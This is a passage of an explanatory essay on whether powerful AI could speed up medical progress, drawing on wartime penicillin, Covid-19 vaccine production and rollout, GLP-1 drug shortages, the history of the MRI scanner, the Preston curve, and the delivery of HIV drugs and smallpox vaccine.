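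The research on synthesis was useful in the 1950s, when chemists learned to make penicillins. Gross and Sampat looked for similar lasting effects across the Committee's whole programme, which covered malaria, blood substitutes, vaccines and many other subjects. The programme spent about $400 million in today's money on some 570 contracts. Gross and Sampat compared subjects that received contracts with subjects that did not, before and after the war.

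The effects were largest in subjects that scientists had hardly studied before 1940. Those with contracts had 50 to 100 per cent more publications a year than before the war, relative to other subjects, and the difference lasted until at least 1970. In the 1950s, there were one or two more new medicines a year in the types of drug that the Committee had supported than in other types, and the result was similar when antibiotics were excluded. Doctors' textbooks changed more slowly. By the early 1950s, coverage of the supported subjects in one leading textbook had grown 20 to 30 per cent more than coverage of other subjects.

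Gross and Sampat tested in several ways whether the Committee had chosen subjects in which research was about to grow anyway. They found no similar growth in research on the medical problems of the First World War, when the government did not fund research in this way, and their results held after they allowed for later government grants. Their comparison of companies is less convincing. Companies in the war programme were up to 25 percentage points more likely than others to launch a new drug in a given year. But officials had picked penicillin producers partly for the quality of their staff, so some of those companies would probably have done well without the contracts.

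Pfizer's history suggests how a production programme could lead to new drugs. Before the war, it was a chemical manufacturer with no experience of developing medicines. After the war, it had the tanks, staff and skills to look for other antibiotics, and it became a leading drug company. The wartime expansion of manufacturing therefore also increased research capacity. Models that treat research and production as separate steps leave out this effect.

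### Covid-19 vaccines: two days of design

Scientists in China published the genome of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. The American company Moderna and US government researchers settled the design of their vaccine two days later. The vaccine uses mRNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. The patient's cells make a copy of the spike on the virus's surface, and the immune system learns to recognise it.

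| Step for the Moderna vaccine | Date | Days after the genome |
|---|---|---|
| Final design | 13 January 2020 | 2 |
| First batch for human trials | 7 February 2020 | 27 |
| First volunteer vaccinated | 16 March 2020 | 65 |
| Start of Phase III | 27 July 2020 | 198 |
| First Phase III result | 16 November 2020 | 310 |
| Emergency authorisation in the US | 18 December 2020 | 342 |

Instant vaccine design would have saved two days out of 342. Amodei's nine-month figure for the mRNA vaccines matches the time from the first volunteer to authorisation, and trials took up nearly all of that time.

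The design took two days only because earlier researchers had done most of the work. In the 2010s, scientists studying MERS, a related disease, learned how to hold the spike protein in the shape that gives the best immune response. Others spent decades learning how to deliver mRNA safely into cells in tiny droplets of fat. Faster research could have completed this work years earlier, and would help most against diseases for which nobody has done such work yet. HIV, for example, still has no vaccine, though scientists have known its genome since the 1980s.

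The trials were quick partly because the vaccines worked so well. In Moderna's trial of about 30,000 people, 185 people given a placebo fell ill with Covid-19, compared with 11 given the vaccine. By the formula for trial size given earlier, four or five cases would have been enough to detect an effect that strong. Moderna had planned for about 150 cases because it could not know beforehand how well the vaccine would work, and because the FDA wanted good evidence that any vaccine was at least 30 per cent effective. The virus was also spreading fast, so cases came quickly.

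The wait for safety data then determined the schedule, at least for Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech. The FDA wanted at least half of the participants to have been observed for two months after their last dose. Pfizer announced on 9 November that its vaccine was more than 90 per cent effective, but did not apply for authorisation until 20 November, when it had enough safety data. The FDA took three weeks to decide. These dates support Amodei's view that a very effective product can get through trials quickly, even with a minimum period of safety monitoring.

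### Making billions of doses

Companies usually wait for good trial results before they build a factory, because most candidates fail. In 2020 governments paid Covid-19 vaccine makers to invest in production before the results came in. The largest effort was Operation Warp Speed, a US programme that funded trials and production for several vaccines at once. Some of this money achieved little. Sanofi and GSK were promised up to $2.1 billion for a vaccine that won European approval only in late 2022, when most people who wanted a vaccine had had one. But paying for early production meant that Pfizer and Moderna could ship doses within days of authorisation.

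Few doses were available when the vaccines were authorised. Pfizer had planned to make 100 million doses in 2020 but halved that target in November, partly because its suppliers took longer than expected to expand. People around the world had received roughly ten million doses of all Covid-19 vaccines by the end of 2020, one billion by late April 2021, five billion by late August and about nine billion by the end of that year. Half of the world's population was still waiting for a first dose until about November 2021. Their wait after authorisation was about as long as the time from genome to authorisation, though the unequal sharing of doses between countries also contributed to it.

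Many of the missing inputs were ordinary factory supplies. Vaccine makers ran short of filters and of the sterile plastic bags in which they grow cells and mix ingredients. The mRNA vaccines also needed special fats that hardly anyone had bought in bulk before. The US government used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to give its own vaccine suppliers priority, much as the War Production Board had done for penicillin. This helped American factories at the expense of others. In spring 2021 the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker, complained that it could not get enough American bags and filters.

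Money and materials did not guarantee usable vaccine either. A factory in Baltimore ruined up to 15 million doses of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine by contaminating them with ingredients from another vaccine. Novavax reported in June 2021 that its vaccine was about 90 per cent effective, but it struggled to show regulators that it could make every batch to the same standard. The FDA did not authorise the vaccine until July 2022. Novavax's production problems delayed the vaccine by more time than any speedup in design could have saved.

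Some of the cheapest extra supply came from getting more doses out of each batch. Pharmacists found that a Pfizer vial labelled for five doses often held six, and extracting the sixth with a suitable syringe gave 20 per cent more vaccine from the same factories. Each Moderna dose contained 100 micrograms of mRNA, and in an early trial half that amount produced a similar antibody response. If regulators had adopted the smaller dose for first vaccinations, Moderna could have supplied twice as many people with the same amount of mRNA. But regulators would have needed more evidence on how well it protected people, and few companies had tested smaller doses early enough. More research could therefore have increased supply without more factories.

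In a 2021 paper in *Science*, Juan Camilo Castillo and fifteen other economists estimated that the capacity to vaccinate three billion people a year against Covid-19 was worth $17.4 trillion, or about $5,800 per person vaccinated. Capacity for another billion people a year would have been worth less per person, because it would only have ended the pandemic some months sooner. They still valued it at $576 to $989 per person, while governments were paying between $6 and $40.

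The figures depend on how much damage each month of the pandemic did, and the economists could not know how new variants would change that. But their lower estimate is more than ten times the highest price, so the conclusion does not depend on precise figures. A company that receives $40 for something worth over $500 to the world will build too few factories unless someone pays for the capacity itself. Governments paid for it in 2020, when the pandemic was shutting down their economies. They have rarely done so for other diseases, and companies with many promising AI-designed drugs would usually have to decide on their own when to risk building a plant.

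### Weight-loss injections and the shortage of pens

The new weight-loss drugs ran short even though their makers had a strong financial incentive to produce more. The drugs imitate GLP-1, a hormone that the gut releases after a meal and that reduces appetite. Novo Nordisk of Denmark sells semaglutide as Ozempic for diabetes and Wegovy for obesity. Eli Lilly's tirzepatide, sold as Mounjaro and Zepbound, also imitates a second gut hormone.

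The FDA approved Wegovy (semaglutide) in June 2021, and demand soon exceeded supply. The agency listed semaglutide as in shortage from 2022 until February 2025, and tirzepatide from December 2022 until late 2024. In 2023 Novo Nordisk held back the low doses that new patients start on, so that existing patients could continue treatment.

The drugs are peptides, short chains of amino acids that are harder to make than most pills. Companies must also fill the injection pens under sterile conditions, because any contamination would be injected into the patient. Few factories could do this on the scale required, and new ones take years to build. Novo announced a $4.1 billion plant in North Carolina in 2024 and expected to complete it between 2027 and 2029. To get capacity sooner, its parent company bought the manufacturer Catalent for $16.5 billion, and Novo bought three of Catalent's filling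 plants for $11 billion. This helped Novo, but buying existing plants doesn't increase the world's total capacity unless the new owner expands them or runs them better.

Better drug discovery could not have ended this shortage in 2022. The companies already had effective drugs, willing patients and plenty of money, but they still needed about three years to meet demand.

Supply has since grown a great deal. Eli Lilly's *Lilly reports third-quarter 2026 financial results, raises full-year guidance* (2026) puts the company's revenue for the quarter at $24.4 billion, up 39 per cent from a year earlier, mainly because of Mounjaro and Zepbound. The two drugs brought in about $16 billion, compared with about $10 billion in the same quarter of 2025. Revenue is only a rough guide to the number of patients, because prices change too.

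### Pills that are easier to make

A pill doesn't need an injection pen or sterile filling. Novo's Wegovy pill, approved in the US in December 2025, contains semaglutide, the same peptide as the injection. It reached about 50,000 prescriptions a week in January 2026, the month it went on sale, according to Close Concerns' *Lilly’s oral GLP-1 RA Foundayo (orforglipron) receives FDA approval for weight loss*.

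But the pill uses far more semaglutide, because the stomach destroys most of the peptide. The full dose is 25 milligrams a day, or 175 a week, compared with 2.4 milligrams a week for the standard injection. One patient on pills therefore needs as much semaglutide as about 73 patients on injections. Novo has relieved the shortage of pens by using much more semaglutide, which is also expensive to produce.

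Lilly's pill, orforglipron, avoids both problems. It is a small molecule, according to BioSpace's *Eli Lilly’s oral obesity pill approved, kicking off renewed Novo rivalry*, so chemists can make it much as they make most pills. It acts on the same receptor as the GLP-1 hormone but is not a peptide, and patients can take it with food. Substitutions like this may be among the more promising ways for faster research to ease manufacturing bottlenecks, because AI has so far done best at designing molecules for known targets.

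Even after such a molecule had been found, approval took years. Lilly licensed orforglipron from the Japanese company Chugai in 2018, eight years before the drug was approved. The two main obesity trials behind the approval treated patients for 72 weeks each. The FDA (2026) approved the drug, under the name Foundayo, just 50 days after Lilly filed the application and 294 days before the deadline. The decision was one of the first under the FDA's voucher scheme for fast reviews.

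Even a pill that is easy to make needs factories if tens of millions of people may want it. Close Concerns lists Lilly's plans for a $6.5 billion plant in Houston to make small-molecule drugs, including orforglipron, and a $1.2 billion investment in Puerto Rico to make more oral medicines. Industrial Info Resources' *Eli Lilly Advances U.S. Manufacturing Buildout* reports that Lilly has since broken ground in Houston and expected to need up to five years before the plant makes any medicine. For the launch, Lilly relied on existing plants and on stock it had made in advance. By the end of 2024, before the main trials had finished, it held about $550 million of products awaiting approval, most of it orforglipron. Governments had paid for the same kind of risk, manufacturing before approval, in 2020, and Lilly took it on because it expected sales to cover the cost.

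So far the pill that is harder to make has sold much better. *礼来Q3营收同比增长39%大超预期* reports that Foundayo brought in $184 million in the third quarter of 2026, well below the $299 million that analysts had forecast. Sales of the Wegovy pill reached 5.4 billion Danish kroner, or roughly $800 million, in the same quarter. Some analysts blame Foundayo's shortfall on the Wegovy pill's head start of several months. Another reason may be that patients lost more weight in the Wegovy pill's main trial than in Foundayo's, although no trial has compared the two directly.

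B.T.'s *Wegovy-pillen har overpræsteret for Novo* (2026) reports that Novo can apparently sell every Wegovy pill it makes. In August, investors and analysts had worried that limited production would cost Novo its lead (Andersen, *Novo endte i forsyningskrise for nogle år siden*, 2026), though management disagreed. In November, Novo raised its forecast for the year while continuing to introduce the pill in new markets (Morningstar, *Novo Nordisk Lifts Outlook as Rollout of Wegovy Weight-Loss Pill Continues*, 2026), which a company facing a severe shortage would be less likely to do. If demand does outgrow Novo's supply of semaglutide, Lilly's simpler molecule will have a clearer advantage.

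The success of these drugs may also affect the supply of older ones. In *Weight-loss drug boom threatens insulin supply, experts warn* (2026), Jay Iyer of the Access to Medicine Foundation warns that companies can earn much more from weight-loss drugs than from insulin. Novo, Lilly and Sanofi supply most of the world's insulin, and Novo plans to phase out some of its older products, including insulin pens. Other companies may fill the gap, and Sanofi is building a new insulin plant in Frankfurt. But if AI produces many more profitable drugs, companies will have more reason to give them factory space and staff, and patients who depend on cheap old medicines could lose out.

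## Industries outside medicine: the MRI scanner and the size of the economy

Penicillin reached patients sooner because food companies already knew how to grow mould in tanks. Barnett and colleagues' main example of medicine's dependence on outside industries is the MRI scanner. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) shows soft tissues such as the brain and spinal cord without X-rays. Barnett and colleagues argue that no medical research budget could have produced scanners in 1925, when nobody could supply liquid helium reliably or in quantity, radio electronics were too crude, and there were no computers to turn the signals into pictures.

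### How a scanner works

The body is full of hydrogen, mostly in water and fat, and the nucleus of each hydrogen atom behaves like a tiny magnet. Inside the scanner's main magnet, slightly more of these nuclei line up with the field than against it. The surplus is only about five in every million at 1.5 tesla, a standard strength for hospital scanners and roughly 30,000 times the strength of the Earth's field. The nuclei also wobble about 43 million times a second for each tesla of field strength. A radio pulse at that frequency tips them over, and as they recover they give off a faint radio signal.

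To locate the signal, the scanner makes the field slightly stronger on one side of the body than on the other, so nuclei on the stronger side give off a higher frequency. The receiver picks up all the frequencies at once, and a computer separates them with a calculation called a Fourier transform. The scanner repeats this many times with different settings to build a picture. Tissues look lighter or darker depending on how much water they contain and how fast their nuclei recover.

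An MRI scanner needs a very sensitive receiver, because the signal is so weak, and a lot of computing. A picture of 256 by 256 dots takes roughly a million multiplications, even with the fast Fourier transform. A clerk doing one every ten seconds would need about a year and a half of working days. Hennig (2023), in *An evolution of low‑field strength MRI*, cites a manufacturer's 1984 brochure that gives the computing time as 6.5 seconds.

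Helium matters because it cools the scanner's magnet. *Ultra-High Field NMR and MRI* (2017) explains that the signal-to-noise ratio rises in proportion to the magnetic field when most of the noise comes from the patient's body. Resistive magnets, which use ordinary copper coils, waste electricity as heat. The strongest one in a commercial whole-body scanner reached 0.27 tesla and used about 120 kilowatts. Power rises with the square of the field, so a similar magnet at 1.5 tesla would need nearly four megawatts. Niobium-titanium wire can carry current without resistance, but only within about 10 degrees of absolute zero. Liquid helium, which boils at 4.2 degrees above absolute zero, keeps it cold enough.

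### What was missing in 1925

The table lists the main steps towards the modern scanner and the people who took them or first used the result.

| Year | Step | Who took it or first used it |
|---|---|---|
| 1908 | First liquid helium | Physicists in Leiden |
| 1946 | Nuclear magnetic resonance in liquids and solids | Physicists at Stanford and Harvard |
| 1952 | Commercial magnetic resonance instruments | Mostly chemists |
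| 1955 | First working superconducting magnet | Physicists |
| 1960s | Niobium-titanium wire | Particle physicists |
| 1969 | Commercial instrument using the Fourier transform | Chemists |
| 1973 | First magnetic resonance image, of two tubes of water | Paul Lauterbur, a chemist |
| 1977 | Images of a human wrist and a human chest | Research groups in Britain and the US |
| 1980 | First commercial scanners, and the first superconducting scanner magnet from a manufacturer | Hospitals |
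| 1983 | First 1.5-tesla scanner, from General Electric | Hospitals |

The date for the superconducting magnet comes from a plaque in Oxford, listed by the Royal Society of Biology, that honours the company Oxford Instruments. Raymond Damadian's group in New York had already used a superconducting magnet for its 1977 chest image, though at only 0.05 tesla.

The industrial inputs did not exist in 1925, as Barnett and colleagues say, but neither did the physics. Physicists worked out the spin of the hydrogen nucleus in 1927 and measured its magnetism in 1933. The Dutch physicist Cornelis Gorter looked for nuclear magnetic resonance in a crystal in 1936 but did not find it. Felix Bloch's team at Stanford and Edward Purcell's at Harvard detected it in 1946. Even in an economy with plenty of helium, a funder in 1925 could not have ordered a scanner, because nobody knew that such a machine was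 possible. The example therefore cannot show whether industry or knowledge was the bottleneck.

Suppose instead that someone had brought the physics back to 1925. John Mallard's group in Aberdeen later built a successful scanner with copper coils and a field of 0.04 tesla. At that strength the nuclei give off signals at about 1.7 megahertz, just above the frequencies of American radio stations in the 1920s. A hundred clerks could have done the arithmetic for one picture in about four days. Engineers would have struggled to keep the field steady and to amplify such a weak signal, and they might well have failed. At best they would have produced a few blurred pictures at enormous cost. This supports Barnett and colleagues on the point that matters most to patients, which is that a scanner hospitals can use every day needs cheap electronics and computing.

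The dates after 1946 suggest that ideas were scarce too. Lauterbur made his 1973 image on a type of instrument that chemists used for routine analysis. In 1960 the Soviet scientist Vladislav Ivanov had applied for a patent on a method that also used a varying magnetic field to locate the signal. Officials rejected the application as "improbable" and approved it only in 1984. Computers were expensive in 1960, so an early scanner would have been slow, but more researchers working on the idea might have produced one years sooner. After Lauterbur published, companies took only about seven years to start selling scanners.

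Research money was also short at times. Lauterbur tried to build a scanner for people, but the only magnet he could afford left an opening of 42 centimetres, too narrow for a human body.

Knowledge and industry also depended on each other. Bloch and Purcell both gained experience with sensitive radio equipment during the Second World War by working on radar or defences against it. Particle physicists' demand for stronger accelerator magnets drove much of the work on superconducting wire. UKRI's *Magnet technology in MRI scanners leads to better care at lower cost* describes how important parts of this technology passed from public laboratories near Oxford to Oxford Instruments. Much of what medicine needed was therefore publicly funded research in other sciences. A country could have increased that research without first producing more steel or cars, although only a fairly rich country could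 have paid for it.

Other fields supplied the wire and the helium for MRI scanners, but hospital demand created most of the superconducting magnet industry. According to *Ultra-High Field NMR and MRI*, making these magnets became commercially viable only around 1980, when companies began building them for whole-body scanners. MRI is still by far the largest market for superconducting equipment.

### Scanners without helium

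Many early scanners used no helium. The 1977 image of a wrist took nine minutes with a resistive magnet. The Aberdeen group's scanner could image a chest in 64 seconds, and in August 1980 it showed a tumour in a patient's chest and secondary cancer in his bones. *Nuclear Magnetic Resonance Imaging Technology*, part of a 1984 study for the US Congress, lists resistive whole-body scanners that one company had installed at hospitals in Houston in 1982 and Boston in 1983. Other companies used permanent magnets, which need no helium or electricity to maintain their field but can weigh up to 100 tons.

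Early scanners had weak fields partly because of helium, but also because some manufacturers followed advice to keep the fields weak. In 1979, for example, David Hoult and Lauterbur calculated that scanners for people should work below about 10 megahertz, which means a field of less than a quarter of a tesla. General Electric's 1.5-tesla scanner showed in 1983 that this advice had been too cautious, and other companies soon copied the machine.

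The stronger magnets cost more, but helium was not the main reason. *Hospital Costs and Strategies*, a chapter of the same study for Congress, estimated the costs of each type in 1983, excluding doctors' fees.

| Magnet | Purchase price | Yearly electricity and coolant | Cost per scan at ten scans a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistive, 0.15 tesla | $800,000 | $30,000 | $180 |
| Permanent, 0.3 tesla | $1.5 million | $8,200 | $253 |
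| Superconducting, 0.5 tesla | $1.5 million | $50,000 | $310 |
| Superconducting, 1.5 tesla | $2 million | $60,000 | $382 |

Electricity and coolant together made up only about 6 per cent of the yearly cost of a 1.5-tesla scanner. The coolant, helium, is a good example of a weak link. Once an industry could supply it, hospitals paid little for it compared with the cost of the machine, but the magnet would not have worked without it. An input's share of the budget can therefore be a poor guide to how much would be lost without it.

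Hennig cites several studies from the period which found that high-field scanners gave a clearer signal but did not significantly improve diagnosis, though hospitals bought them anyway. The studies covered the scans that doctors were doing at the time, and some later methods, such as imaging blood vessels, work better at higher fields. So it seems that helium made high-quality MRI practical, but that MRI could have gone ahead without it.

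Researchers have since found ways to get usable images from weaker magnets, which need less helium. A 0.5-tesla scanner has about a third of the signal-to-noise ratio of a 1.5-tesla one. Repeating a measurement improves the ratio only by the square root of the number of repeats, so making up the difference takes nine times as long. Few patients can lie still for that long, and in the early 1990s there was no other good way to make up the difference. Since then, engineers have built better receivers and faster coils for varying the field, and mathematicians have found ways to reconstruct a picture from fewer measurements. AI can also remove much of the remaining noise.

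In 2019 Adrienne Campbell-Washburn's team lowered the magnetic field of a 1.5-tesla scanner to 0.55 tesla and still got good images. Siemens now sells a scanner of that strength. New sealed magnets hold a small supply of helium and never need a refill, which makes them cheaper to install and run.

Scanners of about 0.05 tesla have also returned, mainly for imaging the head in places that have no standard scanner. They rely heavily on AI to remove noise from their images. Hennig warns that the AI may fail to show a disease that was missing from its training data, and that the image will look good either way. When he asked Indian specialists in 2022 whether these scanners could help meet their country's needs, they firmly rejected the idea and said they wanted scanners of the current standard.

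This is the kind of substitution Amodei expects from powerful AI, in which better research and computing make up for a scarce material. The substitution came 36 years after the first 1.5-tesla scanner. But for most of that time hospitals could buy helium without much trouble and had little reason to look for an alternative, so a determined effort might have taken far less time.

### How medicine borrows technology

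MRI is one case, which Barnett and colleagues chose because it fits their argument. *The Changing Nature of Medical Technology Development* (Gelijns and Rosenberg, 1995) gives broader evidence that makers of medical devices rely heavily on technology from outside medicine, and more often from industry than from universities.

Their most surprising example is the lithotripter, a machine that breaks up kidney stones with shock waves. Physicists at the German aircraft company Dornier were studying why spacecraft and supersonic planes became pitted, and found that raindrops and tiny meteorites caused shock waves when they hit at very high speed. They also discovered by accident that such waves pass harmlessly through the body but shatter brittle material inside it. Dornier then developed the first lithotripter with urologists in Munich.

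Ultrasound scanning came out of submarine warfare, and flexible endoscopes, the tubes that doctors use to look inside the body, needed optical fibres. CT scanners, which combine X-rays from many angles, needed computers. Godfrey Hounsfield developed the first one at EMI, a company best known for its records. According to Hennig, most of the money came from the British health department, although a popular story credits the Beatles' royalties.

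These examples support Barnett and colleagues' argument in the case of devices, but Gelijns and Rosenberg say that drugs are different. Medicines made with biotechnology depend much more on basic research in medical schools and universities. Companies could make human insulin and growth hormone this way after Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen found a way to transfer genes between organisms in the 1970s. The companies still needed tanks, filters and chemicals, but the new technology came from biology. If most future treatments are drugs, a lack of outside industries should hold medicine back less often than the history of MRI suggests. This applies less to machines that repair cells one molecule at a time, which would be much more like devices.

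Borrowing also takes research and medical knowledge. Doctors usually see the need for a device first, and they often build the first version themselves. For the flexible endoscope, academic researchers had to teach the manufacturer how to make the bundles of optical fibre. Some transfers were slow even though the technology was ready. Gynaecologists operated through small cuts using a viewing tube long before general surgeons did, and Gelijns and Rosenberg blame the delay on the boundaries between medical specialties. An AI system that has read the literature of many fields might notice such opportunities sooner, though surgeons would still have to learn the method.

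Gelijns and Rosenberg also warn against treating the time between a scientific discovery and its use as a simple delay. Christiaan Huygens worked out basic principles of how light travels in the seventeenth century, but doctors did not get fibre-optic endoscopes until the 1950s and 1960s, after other people had developed much better glass and ways to manufacture it. We can identify such missing pieces only in hindsight, so it is hard to know today which industries the medicine of 2060 will need.

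### Does a richer economy make people live longer?

Barnett and colleagues' wider claim about the size of the economy would be easier to believe if economic growth had been the main cause of past improvements in health. Economists and demographers have studied whether it was for decades.

The best-known study is the demographer Samuel Preston's *The Changing Relation between Mortality and Level of Economic Development* (1975). He plotted countries' life expectancy against their income per person at different dates in the twentieth century. At each date the points lay near a curve, now called the Preston curve, which rose steeply among poor countries and flattened out among rich ones. Over time the whole curve moved upwards, so life expectancy at a given income was higher in the 1960s than in the 1930s.

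This lets researchers divide the gains into two parts. In an invented example, life expectancy in a country rises from 50 to 62 while its income grows. If the old curve predicts a life expectancy of 52 at the new income, growth explains two of the twelve extra years. The other ten come from the shift of the curve, which reflects everything that helps people live longer at the same income.

*The Determinants of Mortality* (Cutler, Deaton and Lleras-Muney, 2006) reports Preston's estimate that rising income explained only about 15 per cent of the increase in life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. The exact share is uncertain because income figures from the 1930s are unreliable. But no country in 1930 had an income high enough to predict the life expectancy that many countries reached by 1960. China in 2000 had about the same income per person as the United States in the 1880s, but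 its life expectancy was about that of the United States in 1970.

In a later study of developing countries, published in 1980, Preston gave living standards a larger role, attributing about half of the gain to income, literacy and food supply together and the rest to public health. The two estimates measure different things, and Preston recognised that the causes were hard to separate. For example, a family that can read and afford soap benefits more from advice about hygiene.

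Cutler and colleagues reviewed this and much other evidence and concluded that "knowledge, science and technology" are the key to explaining longer lives. English life expectancy stayed at about 41 years between 1820 and 1870, the period of greatest industrialisation, probably because disease spread easily in the growing cities. It then rose steadily, helped by cleaner water and the discovery that germs cause disease. China made most of its progress against infant deaths before its rapid economic growth began around 1980. Cutler and colleagues also found almost no relationship across countries between economic growth and gains in life expectancy from 1960 to 2000.

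*Health income and the Preston Curve* (2022) extends the analysis to 150 years and confirms that the curve moved upwards. Medical knowledge mattered, as well as economic growth and public health services. Life expectancy kept rising from 1920 to 1970, although average incomes stagnated or fell in many countries between 1920 and 1950.

Some economists still think income matters most. Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers argued in a 1996 paper, "Wealthier is Healthier", that economic growth improves health more than any other factor. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson suggested why the effect might be hard to see. When fewer children die, the population grows, which can reduce income per person for a time. Better health would then appear alongside slower economic growth in the data, even if economic growth itself improved health.

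None of these studies tests Barnett and colleagues' claim directly, because the studies compare countries, which can import what others have developed. After the Second World War, poor countries quickly adopted antibiotics, childhood vaccines and methods of controlling mosquitoes that richer countries had taken many decades to develop. Preston's calculation counts all of the benefit as a shift of the curve and none of it as an effect of income. But the benefit may have depended on the income of the rich countries, which had paid for the research and built the first factories. Even Cutler and colleagues accept that income causes some technical progress.

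The world as a whole cannot import technology, so if a treatment needs an industry that exists in no country, somebody has to build that industry first. Preston's 15 per cent is therefore good evidence that a poor country does not have to become rich before its people can live long lives, but it is little evidence about what the richest countries need to raise life expectancy further. The stagnation of the early twentieth century comes closer to a test because it affected many countries at once, though people in those years were still benefiting from earlier discoveries about germs and clean water.

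Past gains may also have required unusually few resources. Most of the early ones came from preventing infections in children. Life expectancy at birth in England rose by 30 years between 1841 and 1950, but life expectancy at age ten rose by only half as much. Clean water required knowledge of germs as well as pipes and filters, but cities could build them with the industry they already had.

More recent gains have come at older ages and have depended more on medicine. Life expectancy in the United States rose by seven years between 1960 and 2000, and lower death rates from heart disease and stroke account for 70 per cent of that gain. David Cutler attributes up to two-thirds of the decline in those death rates to medical advances, which would be about three of the seven years. The drugs and operations responsible cost much more than the mixture of salts and sugar that saves children with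 diarrhoea, but rich countries could afford them with the economies they had. They might also be able to afford a drug that slowed ageing if it were an ordinary pill. Barnett and colleagues' argument is more convincing for treatments such as regenerating whole tissues, for which nobody yet knows what factories would have to make.

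## Delivery: reaching patients with treatments that exist

A poor country can import a medicine without building the industry that makes it, but it still needs a health service that can use it. Someone has to pay for the medicine and transport it, sometimes keeping it cold throughout the journey. Patients need a clinic within reach and staff who know how to give the treatment. Many also need a test for the disease, and enough trust in the treatment to accept it and return for further doses.

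Many people still die of HIV even though researchers have largely solved the medical problem. Antiretroviral drugs suppress the virus, and people who start them early and keep taking them can expect to live nearly as long as anyone else. About 41 million people have the virus, and 570,000 died of HIV-related causes last year, according to World Health Organization (WHO) figures in ABC News' *Generic HIV prevention drug arrives in Zambia* (2026). *Ending AIDS starts with access* (2026), a report from UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV, counts 32.1 million people on treatment, which leaves nearly nine million without drugs that have existed in some form for 30 years.

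Better delivery would not have saved all 570,000 people, because some die despite treatment, but it has already saved many others. *Ending AIDS is within reach* (Kraus and Andre, 2026) puts yearly deaths 73 per cent below their 2004 peak of 2.1 million. That progress depends on money that donors can withdraw, and international aid for HIV fell by 18 per cent in 2025.

### How long new treatments take to spread

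The most commonly quoted figure for the time between medical research and ordinary practice is 17 years. One source for it is a 2000 study by Andrew Balas and Suzanne Boren, who looked at nine procedures, such as flu vaccination, that major trials had shown to be worthwhile. They compared the date of each trial with the share of suitable patients getting the procedure some years later, and found that use grew by an average of 3.2 percentage points a year. At that pace, a procedure takes 15.6 years to reach half of suitable patients. Writing up and publishing the original research adds 1.4 years.

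Two other studies also found a delay of 17 years, but *How long does biomedical research take?* points out that the three measured different, overlapping parts of the process. Their agreement is therefore mostly a coincidence. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 studies of such delays and found that few were comparable, because they measured different things from different starting points.

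The average also relies on Balas and Boren's assumption that use grows by the same amount every year, but new treatments often spread slowly at first and then quickly. Studies that look back from successful treatments leave out the ones that never spread, so the typical wait may be longer than these studies suggest. Some of the delay is useful, since doctors who wait for a second trial sometimes avoid a treatment that turns out not to work.

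The cause of a delay is easier to see in a single case. In 1981 a large US trial found that propranolol, a heart drug already on the market, cut deaths after a heart attack by about a quarter. Fifteen years later only about six in ten suitable patients in US health plans were getting a drug of this type. The share passed nine in ten in the early 2000s, after health plans had begun to publish their results. These patients had doctors, pharmacies and insurance, so most of the delay came from doctors' habits.

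For HIV the main obstacle was price. Combination treatment transformed the disease in rich countries from 1996, but it cost more than $10,000 a year. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a generic version for about $350 a year. New international funds then paid for the drugs, and treatment began to reach millions of people in poorer countries from 2004. Amodei's view that medicines generally come into use once they exist fits both cases, but people died in the years before the medicines reached them.

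### Covid-19 vaccines in 2021

In 2021, vaccine makers produced enough doses for the people at highest risk in every country, though not enough for everyone. WHO wanted each country to vaccinate 40 per cent of its people by the end of the year. About 700 million people lived in countries that the World Bank classed as low-income. Giving 40 per cent of them two doses each would have taken 560 million doses, about 6 per cent of the nine billion given worldwide by the end of 2021.

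Instead, fewer than one in ten people in those countries had received a first dose by then, compared with about three in four in high-income countries. In November, the world was giving six times as many booster doses each day as low-income countries were giving first and second doses.

Rich countries had ordered vaccines early and were due to receive them first. COVAX, the international scheme set up to share vaccines, raised its money later and relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India for supply. When infections surged in India in spring 2021, the Indian government stopped most vaccine exports. COVAX had planned to deliver about two billion doses in 2021 but delivered fewer than half.

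Supply improved late in the year, which exposed other shortages. Many donated doses arrived close to their expiry date, with too little notice for health services to organise staff, transport and publicity. In December alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million doses, mostly for this reason. By the end of 2022, vaccine was plentiful, but only about a quarter of people in low-income countries had had a dose. This was partly because demand was lower, as these countries have young populations and many people had already caught the virus.

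Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated in 2022 that meeting WHO's target everywhere would have saved roughly 600,000 more lives. The estimate comes from a model, and deaths in poor countries are hard to count, so the true number could be quite different. Designing vaccines faster would not have prevented most of these deaths, because the vaccines already existed.

Some of the obstacles came from the product itself, and research could remove them. Pfizer's Covid vaccine at first needed freezers at about −70°C, which few clinics have. The company tested how long the vaccine lasted at higher temperatures, and in May 2021 US regulators let clinics keep thawed vials in an ordinary fridge for a month instead of five days. This took a few months of measurements and didn't require changing the vaccine. Other treatments have needed a redesign before they could reach people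 without good clinics.

### Smallpox vaccine without a fridge

Edward Jenner tested the first smallpox vaccine in 1796, but in 1967 the disease still infected at least ten million people. The traditional liquid vaccine lost its strength within days unless it was kept cold, so it could not be used in much of rural Africa and Asia.

Laboratories had made dried smallpox vaccine since the 1920s, but not reliably on a large scale. In the 1950s, Leslie Collier of the Lister Institute in London developed a practical way to freeze-dry it. *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox*, an interview with D. A. Henderson, who led the campaign, describes a powder that could withstand 37°C for more than a month. A health worker could carry it to a village without ice and mix it with liquid on arrival.

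The second improvement was a new needle. Older instruments wasted vaccine and often damaged the skin. Jet injectors, which replaced them in some countries, were fast but needed maintenance. In the 1960s Benjamin Rubin of Wyeth Laboratories adapted a sewing needle to end in two prongs that held a single drop of vaccine between them. Vaccinators jabbed the needle 15 times into a small patch of the upper arm, then boiled it for 20 minutes and used it again, according to *Smallpox*. It needed about a quarter as much vaccine as earlier methods, so the same laboratories could supply about four times as many people. Almost anyone could learn the technique in a few minutes, and *Smallpox Eradication* gives a success rate above 95 per cent.

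Both inventions would have achieved much less without an organised campaign. WHO's members had voted to eradicate smallpox in 1959, when Collier's method already existed, but they gave the programme little money and progress was slow. When a better-funded programme began in 1967, only a few of the more than 40 laboratories making vaccine used his method. Henderson recalled that perhaps 80 per cent or more of the vaccine meant for the programme was seriously substandard. His team arranged independent testing, wrote a production manual and sent advisers, and UNICEF supplied freeze-drying machines. All the vaccine met the standard by 1973, about two decades after Collier's work.

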